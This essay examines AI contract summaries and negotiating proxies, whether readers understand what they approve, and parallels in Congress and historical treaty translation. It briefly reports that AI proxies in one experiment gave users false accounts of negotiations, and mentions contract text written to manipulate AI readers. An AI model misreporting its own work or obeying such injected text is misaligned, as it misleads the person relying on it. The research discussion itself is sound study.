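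The differences between types of clause are more informative, because the same grader judged them all. A date is usually a single value that a model can copy, while an obligation can have a trigger, an exception and a limit on its scope, all of which the model has to preserve. Yadav and Gurugubelli suggest that models get numbers wrong partly because they substitute familiar figures for the ones in the contract. If so, a model trained mostly on contracts that limit a supplier's liability to a year's payments might report the flour contract's limit as $18,720 instead of $1,560.

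Models with the same overall score can also make opposite mistakes. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B both got the content wrong for about 52% of the clauses they found. GPT-5.2 added a condition to about 11% of these clauses and dropped one from fewer than 3%, while Qwen3-32B dropped a condition from about 12% and added one to about 2%. The bakery owner would be somewhat safer with GPT-5.2, because she could check the contract for a deadline it had invented but wouldn't know to look for one that Qwen3-32B had dropped.

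Longer AI summaries seem to leave out details more often than they add unsupported ones. *Gavel* (2026) checked AI summaries of court cases against a list of 26 items and found median rates of 76.5% for omissions and 26.5% for unsupported details. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best performer, scored 0.97 out of 1 for the date a case began but no more than 0.12 on any of three items about the settlement. A reader would learn little about an agreement from such summaries, although newer models may do better.

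*Measuring Where Intent Gets Lost in Agentic Smart Contract Synthesis* (2026) studied smart contracts, which are programs that carry out a deal automatically. A language model wrote short descriptions of 100 of them, and GPT-5.4 compared each description with the program. It found at least one contradiction in 76 descriptions. One, for example, said that only an administrator could open trading, when anyone could. On average, the descriptions also left out about 15 of the contract's own rules. Automated checks written from the short description caught 66% of the mistakes that testing revealed, compared with 88% for checks written from the complete requirements.

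Overstated certainty has received less attention, but *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) found a similar problem in how models read life insurance contracts. It tested three models on 58 situations under each of ten contracts. A common error was to answer that the insurer would deny a claim when the contract had no clause about the situation. A family who believed that answer might never file a claim that the insurer would have paid.

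People reading for themselves also make mistakes. *Read But Not Understood?* (Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues, 2025) tested how well consumers understood homeowners insurance. Respondents often misread the policy, especially where it promised broad coverage in one place and limited it in another. A reader whose AI summary omits an exclusion may therefore be no worse off than if she had read the policy herself, except that the summary may make her feel she has checked the terms.

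### Whether summaries help people understand

Few experiments have tested whether AI summaries improve lay people's understanding of contracts. No published experiment seems to have given lay readers faulty contract summaries and counted how many noticed the errors.

*TermSight* (Huang, August and Sundaram, 2025) comes closest to testing understanding. Twenty people read the real terms of service of two online companies, with ten minutes for each. For one company they used an ordinary web page. For the other they used the TermSight tool, which shows one-sentence AI summaries beside the original text and uses color to mark terms that favor the company or the user. Nineteen of the 20 preferred TermSight. Participants found the terms easier to read with it and felt they understood them better, but they correctly answered an average of 2.00 out of six questions with TermSight and 2.15 without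 it.

The experiment was so small that it could easily have missed a modest benefit, such as a gain of half a question. Huang and colleagues also wrote the questions so that people needed the original text to answer them fully, because they mainly wanted to check that the tool did no harm. Still, the gap between feeling informed and being informed should concern anyone who approves contracts from summaries. For example, *Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (Soneji, Panda and colleagues, 2025) found that most users say they understand short descriptions of online terms, but such answers don't show whether they do.

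*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with a more encouraging result. Each of 4,563 people was randomly assigned to read either original texts or versions that Google's AI had simplified. Those who read the simplified versions scored about four percentage points higher on comprehension questions. The gain was slightly smaller for legal texts and much larger for medical research. The system was designed to simplify the language while losing as little information as possible, so the result may not apply to a summary that cuts twelve pages to ten lines.

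Interviews suggest that people want more than a shorter contract. In Huang, Kar and colleagues' *Living Contracts* (2026), 18 people tried prototype tools for apartment leases. They described feeling pressed to sign quickly and unsure of their legal rights, and they liked features that showed a clause's possible consequences or flagged clauses that might be unlawful. Some worried that such tools would misrepresent the contract. Even a faithful summary can mislead a tenant if it repeats an unenforceable clause without comment, so a useful summary sometimes has to include information from outside the contract.

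Research on other subjects suggests that a slanted summary could influence a decision. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), about 2,000 people saw search results on public issues, and most also saw an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. The summaries shifted attitudes and intentions, especially among people who knew little about the issue or trusted AI. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that shoppers were more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews than after reading a human one. The bakery owner knows little about liability clauses, so a summary that opened with her 13% saving might well persuade her to sign.

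### The case for smart readers

Optimists expect AI to end the problem of unread contracts. In *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers*, Arbel and Becher (2022) used the term "smart readers" for tools that read and assess contracts on people's behalf. They expect these tools to simplify contracts, tailor explanations to each person, interpret difficult clauses and compare terms across companies. If enough customers used the tools and stopped dealing with companies that had bad terms, those customers could become the informed minority that software licenses never had.

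Arbel and Becher later tested early models on real consumer contracts. *How Smart are Smart Readers?* reports that smart readers cut the contracts' length by 67% and reading time by nearly 15 minutes. Averaged across models, the text became easier by about one and a half school grades. Only the best model turned college-level text into something a fifth-grader could read.

The simplified clauses also had some of the faults described above. One version of the Wall Street Journal's arbitration clause left out the customer's right to complain to government agencies. Netflix's terms made payments non-refundable "to the extent permitted by the applicable law", but one simplified version said flatly that Netflix could not refund them. Arbel still considers such tools a marked improvement on not reading at all. The examples come from GPT-4-era models, so they show what can go wrong but not how often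 it does now.

Shortening a contract doesn't necessarily make it worth reading. For the $64 program discussed earlier, cutting the license by 67% would lower the cost of reading it from $3.33 to $1.10, still more than the 64 cents that reading saves on average. A summary would have to take less than two minutes to read, so the software would have to choose which terms to include. That could make smart readers worth using for small purchases, but it would also make omissions harder for the buyer to detect. Arbel and Becher concede in *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022) that people may not use the tools even if they are free.

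### How companies and courts might respond

Companies may change their contracts once AI systems read them. In *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, the legal blogger profhoffman expects companies to make the grounds for refusing a customer vaguer and the procedures stricter. An AI system can challenge a clear exclusion in several ways, but it can do less against a standard such as "in the landlord's reasonable judgment", because the dispute then depends on facts that the customer may not have.

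The miller could follow this strategy in response to smart readers by replacing his $1,560 limit with "fair compensation, as the Seller reasonably determines" and shortening the deadline for complaints to 12 hours. The contract would be easier to summarize, but the bakery owner couldn't rely on it as much. Even an accurate summary that reported both terms wouldn't tell her how much she would receive after a bad delivery.

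This is only a prediction, and companies could also respond by writing clearer, more detailed terms. Profhoffman takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any contract can cover everything. A commenter on the essay adds that each extra term gives an AI system more to attack, because terms can conflict.

A dishonest drafter might instead write text meant to manipulate the AI reader. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, who work for the contract-review company Ivo AI, write that they know of few real cases and that a leading model detected most of their test examples.

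Courts and legislators could make matters worse by assuming that smart readers have solved the problem, and Arbel and Becher warn that they may become less vigilant too soon. Profhoffman expects courts to start treating AI help as normal and to penalize people who don't use it. If courts applying the duty to read treated access to a free AI reader as a chance to read the contract, a judge would have less sympathy for an owner who missed the liability clause, even if her AI had missed it too.

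### A summary from the proxy that negotiated the deal

Smart readers, AI tools that explain contracts, were supposed to work for the person signing. An AI proxy that summarizes a contract it negotiated is reporting on its own work, and proxies in Pan and colleagues' experiment sometimes gave their users false accounts of a negotiation. If its instructions didn't mention liability, even an honest proxy could fail to bargain over the liability clause and then leave it out of the summary.

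A separate system would help with this problem, but it would need the record of the bargaining as well as the contract. With only the contract, it couldn't tell the owner about the miller's offer of full liability. It would also need to come from someone who doesn't profit if she signs.

It isn't clear how different the second system has to be. Yadav and Gurugubelli had one model, Gemma 4, check its own reports on 120 contracts through a staged debate. Some copies of the model challenged each report, others defended it with quotations, and another searched the contract again. Reports of clauses that didn't exist fell by 45%, from 524 to 287. Reports that gave the wrong content for a clause barely changed, from 642 to 641.

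Yadav and Gurugubelli think the debate failed to correct content because the challenger shared the original model's assumptions. A model that expects a certain liability limit when it reads the contract will probably expect the same limit when it checks. Repeating the debate with another company's model as the challenger would test this explanation.

### Links, second opinions and lists of unusual terms

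The simplest safeguard is to link each sentence of a summary to the passage it describes. In a study of TermSight, 19 of the 20 users clicked through from a summary to the original terms, and the 20 averaged 17 clicks each. But they were paid to take part and had no other task for ten minutes. A busy owner with a hundred contracts a year would probably click less.

A summary sentence can also be wrong even when it links to a source. A Stanford study of legal research tools found that systems designed to draw on real sources still produced false or unsupported content more than 17% of the time. Those tools are now old, but *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that the problem is broader than invented sources, because a claim can cite a real document that doesn't support it. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*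 (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) gives an example in which a summary describes a $10 million life insurance policy. The linked testimony contains the amount but doesn't mention life insurance.

Links can't reveal an omission either, since a missing sentence has no link. Farzi and colleagues' prototype extracts a list of facts from the full document, then shows which of them the summary leaves out. For the flour contract, the list could include the 48-hour deadline even if the summary didn't. They haven't tested the prototype on users, and the AI system that extracts the list can miss facts too.

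**A second model** could do the checking instead, but it will also make errors. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared models' verdicts with a person's on 492 sentences from summaries of non-legal texts. The best model disagreed with the person on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the type of text, and the worst on up to 29%. If one sentence in a 20-sentence summary is wrong, a checker with a 10% error rate would probably catch it, but would also flag about two correct sentences. The owner would have to look up about three passages to find one mistake, which is still much quicker than reading the whole contract.

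Checkers can miss serious errors too. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) tested models on South Korean court decisions, including one that held a mortgage contract void because a party lacked the capacity to make decisions. One small model accepted a summary in which the Supreme Court agreed with reasoning it had rejected. Another accepted a summary that gave the right outcome but omitted the court's main reasons. Better models may catch such errors, and even an imperfect second opinion can be useful. In *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026), researchers compared their own answers about privacy policies with a model's and found some of their own mistakes.

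**A list of unusual terms** would save the owner from reading about clauses that every contract contains. To produce one, a system needs a baseline for what is normal. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Legalese*, converted 10,000 websites' privacy policies into a standard form, which lets them compare a company with others in its industry. Such a comparison is more selective than a list of every term that favors the company, because people in Soneji and colleagues' survey thought about two-thirds of the terms they saw favored the company.

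For the bakery owner, though, a comparison with the market would probably fail. Limits on liability are common in supply contracts, so a list of unusual terms might well leave out the clause that could cost her $38,440. The clause is unusual only compared with her wholesaler's terms. A system that compared the new contract with the old one could flag it without any data on other bakeries.

Neither kind of list has much evidence behind it yet, and even a good warning helps only readers who take it in. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) gave 293 parents the privacy policy of a children's learning app in one of six designs, then tested their comprehension. The most successful design ended with a timed slide recap, but only 42% of the parents who saw it passed on their first attempt. Of all the parents who retook the test, 66% improved.

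A proxy could likewise ask the bakery owner who would pay if contaminated flour made her customers ill, and accept her approval only once she answered correctly. The proxy would have to base the question on the contract rather than the summary, because an owner whose summary wrongly promised free replacement flour could otherwise pass by repeating the mistake.

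## Legislators voting on texts they have not read

Members of the US Congress don't have to show that they understand a text before they vote on it. They often approve texts too long for any of them to read, which bind millions of people who haven't read them either. Since 1974, Congress has had a procedure for approving trade agreements that somebody else negotiated. This procedure, called trade promotion authority or "fast track", lets Congress set the aims and study the text for months, then vote once without amendments. The House of Representatives took much less care over a 2025 budget bill, and within two weeks two members who had voted for it said they hadn't known about parts of it.

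### How fast track works

The US Constitution gives Congress power over foreign trade, but the president negotiates with other governments. Congress set tariffs itself for about 150 years, then in 1934 began letting presidents lower them within limits it approved in advance. According to *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2019), a guide by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, this authority was no longer enough by the 1960s. Trade talks had moved on to subjects such as safety rules and government purchasing, where keeping a promise could require changing American law.

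The latest version of fast track is in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 114–26* (2015). It lists 13 overall objectives for trade agreements, including more open markets and respect for workers' rights, and more detailed ones for subjects such as farming and digital trade. An agreement qualified for fast track only if it made progress toward these objectives and the president followed a timetable.

| When | What had to happen |
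|---|---|
| 90 days before talks | The president tells Congress the specific objectives |
| 30 days before talks | The president publishes a detailed summary of them |
| During talks | Negotiators consult the main committees and show documents, including classified ones, to any member who asks |
| 90 days before signing | The president tells Congress that he intends to sign |
| 60 days before signing | The president publishes the text online |
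| Within 60 days after signing | The president lists the changes needed in US law |
| Within 105 days after signing | The International Trade Commission, an independent agency, reports on the likely economic effects |
| 30 days before the bill | Congress receives the final legal text |
| After the bill arrives | Committees have 45 working days, each house debates for at most 20 hours, and a simple majority decides |

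A promise to a foreign government that the president kept from Congress until after the bill's introduction would have no legal force.

Negotiators want the ban on amendments because other countries may hold back their best offers if Congress can rewrite the deal. This fear has some basis. In the 1960s American negotiators promised to abolish a way of valuing imports called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to approve the change.

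Under fast track, Congress gives up its power to amend the bill or delay it indefinitely, and senators cannot filibuster it. Congress can still vote the bill down. The two houses can also withdraw fast track from an agreement if they both find that the president failed to consult them or neglected the negotiating objectives. Either house can change its own rules at any time.

An ordinary member has much less control than Congress as a whole. As the Congressional Research Service explains, a resolution to withdraw fast track from both houses can reach a vote only if the trade committees let it through. Those committees can also hold a "mock markup", in which they amend a draft of the bill before the president formally submits it. The president doesn't have to accept their changes but often does.

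Congress eventually approved every agreement that presidents submitted under fast track, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2024). The final vote may be a formality, or negotiators may avoid deals that Congress would reject. Some evidence supports the second explanation, because Congress had the administration renegotiate parts of several agreements before voting, including the 2020 agreement with Mexico and Canada. Congress can therefore use its power to reject a whole agreement to get parts of it changed, provided that it objects early enough.

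Fast track expired in July 2021 and was still unavailable in November 2026. Presidents can still negotiate trade agreements, but Congress could amend any bill to carry them out. Presidents have instead made narrower agreements that need no change in the law, along with nonbinding trade commitments. LeClercq (2026), in *Democrats won Congress. Now they must win back trade policy*, argues that Congress lost its main say over trade negotiations when it let fast track lapse, and that rushed deals followed. LeClercq, a former American trade official, wants Congress to take back control, but the argument is plausible because Congress cannot amend agreements that never reach it.

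### How the final vote shapes the bargain

A final vote affects the negotiations long before it happens. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international bargaining as a game at two tables. A negotiator faces a foreign counterpart at one table and must satisfy people at home at the other. Putnam calls the deals that would win a vote at home the negotiator's "win-set". The two sides can conclude an agreement only if it is in both win-sets.

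Suppose a foreign country charges a 20% tariff on American beef and offers to lower it in exchange for a fixed list of American concessions. Its parliament will not go below 4%. Of the 100 members of the American legislature, 51 would accept a tariff of 12% and 67 would accept 8%, but getting all 100 votes would take a tariff of 3% or less. If negotiators split the difference between the parliament's limit and the legislature's, the result depends on how many votes the deal needs.

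| Votes needed | Highest tariff the legislature would accept | Possible deals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 12% | 4% to 12% | 8% |
| 67 | 8% | 4% to 8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3% | None | No deal |

A stricter ratification requirement helps the Americans get a better deal, unless it is so strict that no deal is possible. Negotiators take advantage of this. During talks over the Panama Canal, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy 67 senators.

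The example also shows why amendments are a problem. If the negotiators settled on 8% and the legislature then changed it to 5%, the foreign parliament might give in, since 5% is still within its limit. Foreign negotiators who expected this would refuse to go as low as 8%. Putnam counts any amendment as a rejection unless the other side accepts it.

Putnam's model implies that legislators can weaken their own bargaining position by not reading an agreement. Suppose the deal at 8% also contains a clause extending drug patents, and 20 of the 67 members who would vote yes would vote no if they knew about it. The deal would pass with 67 votes if members didn't read it, but fail with 47 if they did. Foreign negotiators who realize this can ask for the clause, and the American side can't credibly reply that the legislature would never accept it.

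The same is true of the bakery owner. Her proxy can tell the miller, "She will never sign a contract that limits your liability," but this helps only if the miller believes that she will notice the clause.

### The clause on pages 278 and 279

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's 1,037-page main tax and spending bill by a single vote. According to The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025), the final version reached the floor at 10:40 p.m., about eight hours before the vote.

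On June 3 Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, wrote that she had not known about a section that would stop states from regulating AI for ten years. She said the section was on pages 278 and 279, the Washington Examiner reported, and that she would vote against the bill if it still included the section when it came back from the Senate. Two days later she told a hearing, "I thought I was voting on taxes, energy, and border security", according to MeriTalk.

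Representative Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, told a town hall meeting that he had been unaware of a clause limiting judges' power to hold people in contempt for violating court orders. Like Greene, he said he would have voted no.

Nobody can check what either of them knew, and The New York Times points out that blaming a bill's size is a convenient way to defend an unpopular vote. But if they were telling the truth, their ignorance decided the result, because the margin was one vote and either of them could have defeated the bill as it stood. House leaders would probably have dropped a clause to save the rest, so each of them could have changed the text but didn't know there was a reason to.

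Senators first tried to save the AI moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money, PolitiFact reported. A few Republicans still objected, and on July 1 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). The bill became law that month without it.

### Leaders who control what members know

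Greene's experience fits a pattern that Curry (2011) found in the House. *Information Control* draws on 30 interviews with members and staff and data on important bills from 2001 to 2008. Most members have too little time and too few staff to study most bills, so they rely on party leaders and committee chairs to tell them what a bill does. Those leaders also want the bill to pass, so they may withhold its text, call a vote at short notice or put many subjects into one large bill. They do this particularly to pass their own priorities and when outside groups might interfere.

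Curry opens with the economic stimulus bill of 2009, whose final version had 175,000 words. At 200 words a minute, it would take about 14.5 hours to read, but House members had only 13 hours, including the night, before debate began. If the 2025 bill had as many words per page as the 2009 bill, it would have taken nearly 14 hours to read, and members had eight. Democrats controlled the House in 2009 and Republicans in 2025, so both parties have done this.

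A leader who explains a bill to get it passed is in the same position as a proxy that summarizes a contract it negotiated. Both can win approval without lying, because they choose what to mention.

### When relying on others is reasonable

Reading every bill would be a poor use of a legislator's time and often wouldn't help. Curry points out in *To Be Effective Legislators, Members of Congress Need Expert Resources* that most members lack the technical knowledge to understand what a bill would do even when they read it.

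*Good Intentions Cue Taking Committee Reports and Congress*, a law review article, argues for relying on specialists. Members often stay on the same committee for years and become experts in its subject. On bills outside their own expertise, they take voting cues from colleagues who specialize in the subject. On this view, a yes vote may mean only that a member trusts the people who studied the text, not that the member approves of it.

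This is a sensible way to run a legislature, and it resembles the way the bakery owner relies on a broker. But it works best when the specialist and the member want the same thing. Greene trusted her party's leaders on taxes and border security, where she agreed with them, but she disagreed with them about the AI section of the same bill because she thought it violated states' rights. An expert on AI could have explained the section to her but couldn't have decided for her how much those rights mattered.

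She also didn't need expertise to correct her mistake. The section was about two pages long, and she understood it once she knew it was there. A good list of the bill's contents might have been enough to alert her to it.

Rival experts can supply such a list, since opponents have good reason to point out what the leaders leave out. In this case, Democrats repeatedly objected to the AI moratorium, and Representative Brendan Boyle raised it during the debate. But Democrats opposed the whole bill, so a Republican might not have listened closely to their complaints about one part of it. The objection succeeded in the Senate, where some of the critics were Republicans. Such warnings seem to help only when legislators are willing to believe the person giving them.

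Under fast-track law, committees representing industry, labor and other interests must report on an agreement within 30 days after the president announces that he will sign it. The International Trade Commission writes its own assessment, and both the text and the assessment are public. Members of Congress who read none of the agreement can still hear from several people who have read it and don't all want the same result.

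### Whether more reading time helps

No published study seems to have tested whether a minimum reading period changes what legislators know or how they vote. House rules give members 72 hours to read a bill, but a majority can waive the requirement. Curry's findings suggest that leaders are most likely to shorten that time on the bills they care about most, which tend to be important.

The 2025 bill offers some indirect evidence that giving people time doesn't make them read. Eight hours was clearly too short, but the contempt clause had come out of committee three weeks before the House vote, and Flood still missed it. The students who signed up for NameDrop, the fictitious social network, also had as long as they wanted and spent less than a minute on its terms.

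The AI moratorium fared differently. Nearly six weeks passed between the House and Senate votes, and in that time state officials protested, journalists wrote about it and Greene herself found out. A reading period may therefore help outsiders with a reason to search the text more than it helps the legislators voting on it. One careful reader can also help every member, because they all vote on the same text.

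A waiting period works only if legislators vote on the text that was published. Negotiators made substantive changes to the agreement with Mexico and Canada after it was first published, and Congress didn't receive the new version before the bill was introduced, according to the Congressional Research Service. A waiting period gives little protection if the parties can change the text near the end without restarting the period.

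### Texts negotiated by AI proxies

Suppose two governments used AI proxies to negotiate a trade agreement, and the proxies finished a 1,000-page text in an afternoon. Congress could still take 60 days to study it, and the whole process would be far quicker than talks that last for years. But two months of review would seem much longer when the bargaining took only an afternoon, and the governments would probably face pressure to shorten it.

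Consultation during the talks would be harder to preserve. Under fast track, negotiators have to brief the committees as the talks proceed, including immediately before they initial an agreement. If AI proxies finished the talks in an afternoon, negotiators couldn't do that unless the proxies stopped and waited. Otherwise, committee members, who now learn about an agreement partly by following how it develops, would first see it when it was finished. They would know little more than the colleagues who look to them for advice, and might have to ask an AI system what the agreement meant.

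In other ways legislators could be better off. Proxies can keep a complete record of every offer, whereas human diplomats make some bargains in private conversation. Opposition parties, unions and newspapers could use AI to search the text within minutes. A system given Greene's views on states' rights might well have flagged pages 278 and 279 for her. But if all these readers used the same model, they could all overlook the same clause. They would also need access to the record, which governments may want to keep secret.

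Private contracts are a harder case, because they have no opposition party and usually no public record. The bakery owner learns about the flour contract mainly from her own proxy, and the miller's proxy has no reason to warn her. Putnam notes that negotiators on opposite sides often work together to get a deal ratified, since each needs the other's constituents to approve it. Two proxies instructed to reach an agreement could likewise share an interest in her approval.

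## Interpreters, envoys and brokers

The bakery owner depends on her proxy for nearly everything she knows about the miller. Rulers who dealt with foreigners in a language they couldn't read depended on interpreters in the same way, and some of these rulers signed treaties whose two versions differed on the most important point. Envoys far from home and estate agents have also had the advantage of knowing more than the people they worked for.

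### What the chiefs signed at Waitangi

The British government sent a naval captain, William Hobson, to obtain sovereignty over New Zealand from the Māori chiefs, or *rangatira*. Hobson and his officials drafted a treaty in English, and James Busby, a British official living there, wrote most of its second article. At 4 p.m. on February 4, 1840, Hobson took the draft to Henry Williams, the senior Anglican missionary in the area, and asked for a Māori version by the next morning. Williams worked on it with his son Edward, who was 21 and had grown up speaking the local dialect. Busby then checked the result and changed one word.

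The Waitangi Tribunal's *He Whakaputanga me te Tiriti The Declaration and the Treaty* (2014) compares the two texts in detail. (The Tribunal is a permanent commission that investigates Māori claims against the state.)

| Subject | English text | Māori text, translated back |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | The chiefs give the Queen sovereignty | The chiefs give the Queen *kawanatanga*, or governorship |
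| Article 2, property | They keep possession of their lands, forests and fisheries | They keep *tino rangatiratanga*, full chiefly authority, over their lands, villages and treasures |
| Article 2, land sales | The Queen gets an exclusive right of "preemption" | They agree to sell her land that its owners are willing to part with |
| Article 3 | Māori gain the rights of British subjects | Much the same |

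Missionaries had formed *kawanatanga* from *kawana*, their version of "governor". The chiefs knew of the governors of New South Wales, and the Māori Bible called Pontius Pilate a *kawana*. A former bishop told the Tribunal that *kawana* in the Bible usually meant someone who served a higher ruler, and that the higher ruler was usually called a *rangatira*. A chief could therefore reasonably conclude that he was accepting a governor while keeping his own authority.

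The chiefs were essentially monolingual and Hobson didn't know Māori, so neither side could compare the texts. The Spinoff's *What did the Māori chiefs say before the signing of the Treaty* describes Hobson addressing the chiefs through Williams, so the treaty's translator also interpreted the discussion of it. Just before the signing, the mission's printer, William Colenso, asked Hobson whether the chiefs understood what they were agreeing to. By Colenso's account, Hobson replied that he had done all he could and that they had heard Williams read the treaty.

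The chiefs probably understood what Williams read to them. The linguist Patu Hohepa pointed out to the Tribunal that the Māori text had only 20 sentences and fewer than 400 words, and that the chiefs heard it several times over two days. A comprehension test like the ones researchers have tried on privacy policies would not have revealed the problem, because the chiefs could have answered every question about the Māori text correctly while Britain prepared to act on the English one.

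Historians disagree about whether Williams meant to mislead the chiefs. His bishop had urged him to persuade them to surrender sovereignty, and he owned a lot of land. Paul Moon and Sabine Fenton argue that he expected the new government to treat his land claims favorably in return. James Belich thinks that Williams and his son may have slanted the translation because they believed that only the treaty could save Māori from the settlers. Alan Ward and Michael Belgrave regard Williams as an honest man who thought he was protecting Māori land.

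Much of the argument concerns the word *mana*, a chief's authority and standing. An 1835 declaration of Māori independence had used it for sovereign power, and Ruth Ross pointed out in 1972 that the treaty omits it. Judith Binney answered that asking chiefs to sign away their *mana* would have been "insane". This is an awkward defense of the translation, because it suggests that the chiefs would not have signed a clearer text. Some evidence for that comes from Sydney, where the governor of New South Wales offered visiting South Island chiefs a treaty that same month. His version stated plainly that they could sell land only to the Crown. They refused to sign, and Binney considers the plainer wording one of the reasons.

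However, an honest translator with only one night could have produced much the same result. Even Busby, who knew Māori well and had helped write the English draft, accepted all of the translation except that one word. The linguist Bruce Biggs thought no single word could have conveyed "sovereignty", and that the translation needed definitions, as a statute does. The English text wasn't settled either. Hobson sent his superiors four copies that did not fully match, and Parkinson (2004) concludes in *Preserved in the Archives of the Colony* that the copy Williams worked from is lost, though its wording survives in later transcripts.

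Between 43 and 46 chiefs signed at Waitangi on February 6, and about 500 people signed elsewhere over the following months. Some of them signed a sheet in English at Waikato Heads and Manukau. Hobson proclaimed British sovereignty over the whole country in May, while his agents were still collecting signatures.

The Waitangi Tribunal ruled on the northern chiefs' agreement 174 years later. Its announcement, *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014), explains that Britain had drafted and presented the treaty, so Britain had to make its intentions clear. The agreement therefore consisted of what the chiefs had accepted based on what Hobson and his agents told them. The chiefs had agreed to a governor who would control British subjects and have a status equal to their own. The Tribunal did not decide how the Crown acquired the sovereignty it exercises today. In a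 later volume, it found that the Crown had systematically denied northern Māori the authority the treaty promised them, as Te Ao Māori News reports in *Tribunal Crown governance denied Te Raki Māori authority guaranteed by Te Tiriti* (2025).

A court would probably treat the bakery owner less generously. If her proxy told her that the miller would cover all losses, but the contract limited his liability to $1,560, the miller could usually rely on the contract because he hadn't written the proxy's summary. Hobson's side, by contrast, had supplied both the treaty and the explanation.

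### Article 17 at Wuchale

Menelik II, the new emperor of Ethiopia, signed a treaty of friendship and trade with Italy at Wuchale on May 2, 1889. Under Article 17 of the Amharic version, he could use Italy's help in dealing with other governments. In the Italian version he consented to use it, which Italy read as a duty that made Ethiopia a protectorate, a country whose foreign affairs another state controls. A separate article declared that the two versions agreed perfectly and were equally valid.

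Pietro Antonelli, the Italian envoy, had spent much of the previous decade in the country and knew Amharic. Menelik couldn't read Italian and relied on an Ethiopian interpreter, Yosef Neguse. Menelik discovered the difference after he wrote to European rulers about his coronation. Britain and Germany replied that he should communicate through Italy, which had already informed other governments of its claim.

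Menelik protested in 1890 and renounced the treaty in 1893. War followed, and on March 1, 1896, his army defeated the Italians at Adwa, where about 6,000 soldiers on the Italian side and at least 3,900 Ethiopians died. In a new treaty that October, Italy gave up the Wuchale agreement and recognized Ethiopia's independence.

Historians also dispute Antonelli's motives. Sven Rubenson argued in 1964 that Antonelli knew the Amharic text imposed no duty, and Carlo Giglio defended him the following year. The case against Antonelli seems stronger than the case against Williams, because Antonelli represented the side that gained and could compare the versions himself. But he could have known Amharic well enough to negotiate in it and still missed a difference between the two legal texts.

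Discovering the mistranslation gave Menelik a reason to fight, but he recovered his independence because he had an army of at least 73,000 men. Māori communities also learned that Britain's reading differed from theirs, but settlers soon outnumbered Māori, who could not make Britain accept their version.

### The sultan's interpreters

The Ottoman sultans employed their own interpreters, which seems safer than relying on the other side's translator, as the chiefs did at Waitangi. But the sultans' interpreters became some of the most powerful people in the empire.

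A dragoman interpreted between European languages and Turkish, Arabic or Persian. Few Muslim officials learned European languages, while wealthy Greek families from the Phanar district of Constantinople sent their sons to study in Italy. Panagiotis Nikousios, a graduate of Padua, became the personal physician of the grand vizier, the sultan's chief minister. The vizier appointed him Grand Dragoman in about 1661, and Nikousios later helped negotiate the end of a long siege in Crete. His successor, Alexander Mavrocordatos, was one of the Ottoman Empire's two negotiators at the peace of Karlowitz in 1699. In time, the Grand Dragoman became in effect the empire's deputy foreign minister.

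These men were admitted to negotiations because they knew things few others did, and they became hard to replace because they were present every time. Viziers changed, but the dragoman remembered what earlier envoys had promised. The job also stayed within a small group of families, who taught their sons the languages and the business. Several Grand Dragomans went on to rule Moldavia or Wallachia, in what is now mostly Romania, on the sultan's behalf.

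Interpreters could also have more than one patron. The Venetians gave large presents to Yunus Bey, a dragoman whom the sultan sent to them in 1532. Foreign ambassadors in Constantinople often hired Ottoman subjects as dragomans, and complained that these dragomans softened harsh messages because they feared the officials who would hear them.

States responded by training their own interpreters. Venice began sending young men to Constantinople to learn Turkish in 1551, France set up a similar scheme in 1669, and Austria opened a school in Vienna in 1754. The Ottomans waited until the Greek revolt of 1821, when they executed the Grand Dragoman and created a Translation Office to train their own staff. The office remained a minor department until the 1830s, when military defeat made European diplomacy urgent and the office's pay and standing rose.

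The reform ended the government's dependence on a few families and, as more officials learned French, gave it more people who could tell whether a translation was right. Interpreters could still gain power, and two of the office's early translators, Âli Pasha and Fuad Pasha, later became grand viziers.

### An envoy who ignored his recall

Nicholas Trist, the chief clerk of the US State Department, had power as a negotiator because he was far from Washington. President James Polk sent him to Mexico in 1847 to negotiate an end to the Mexican-American War. In October Polk ordered him home, partly because he thought an American envoy waiting for offers made the country look too eager for peace. The order took about six weeks to arrive. By then Trist believed peace was within reach and would be lost if he left, so he stayed and explained why in a letter of about 65 pages.

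Nicholas Trist signed the Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo on February 2, 1848, after the United States had recalled him. Mexico gave up 55% of its territory, and the United States paid $15 million. The Mexican negotiators knew about the recall. Under Hobbes's rules, they were dealing with Trist at their own risk, since they had only his word that his government would accept the treaty.

Polk was furious with Trist but sent the treaty to the Senate, which removed an article on land grants and approved the rest by 38 votes to 14. Mexico accepted the changes. This was ratification in the narrow legal sense. Polk and the senators could read every term before they decided, so their approval met the condition that the bakery owner's might not.

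Polk was not entirely free to reject the treaty, though. It largely followed his original instructions, and he worried that Congress would refuse to pay for more war if he turned down terms he had once asked for. Trist could not bind his government, but he made refusal harder by presenting it with a finished deal. An AI proxy that returns with a signed offer that expires at five o'clock puts its principal in a similar position.

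### What the telegraph changed

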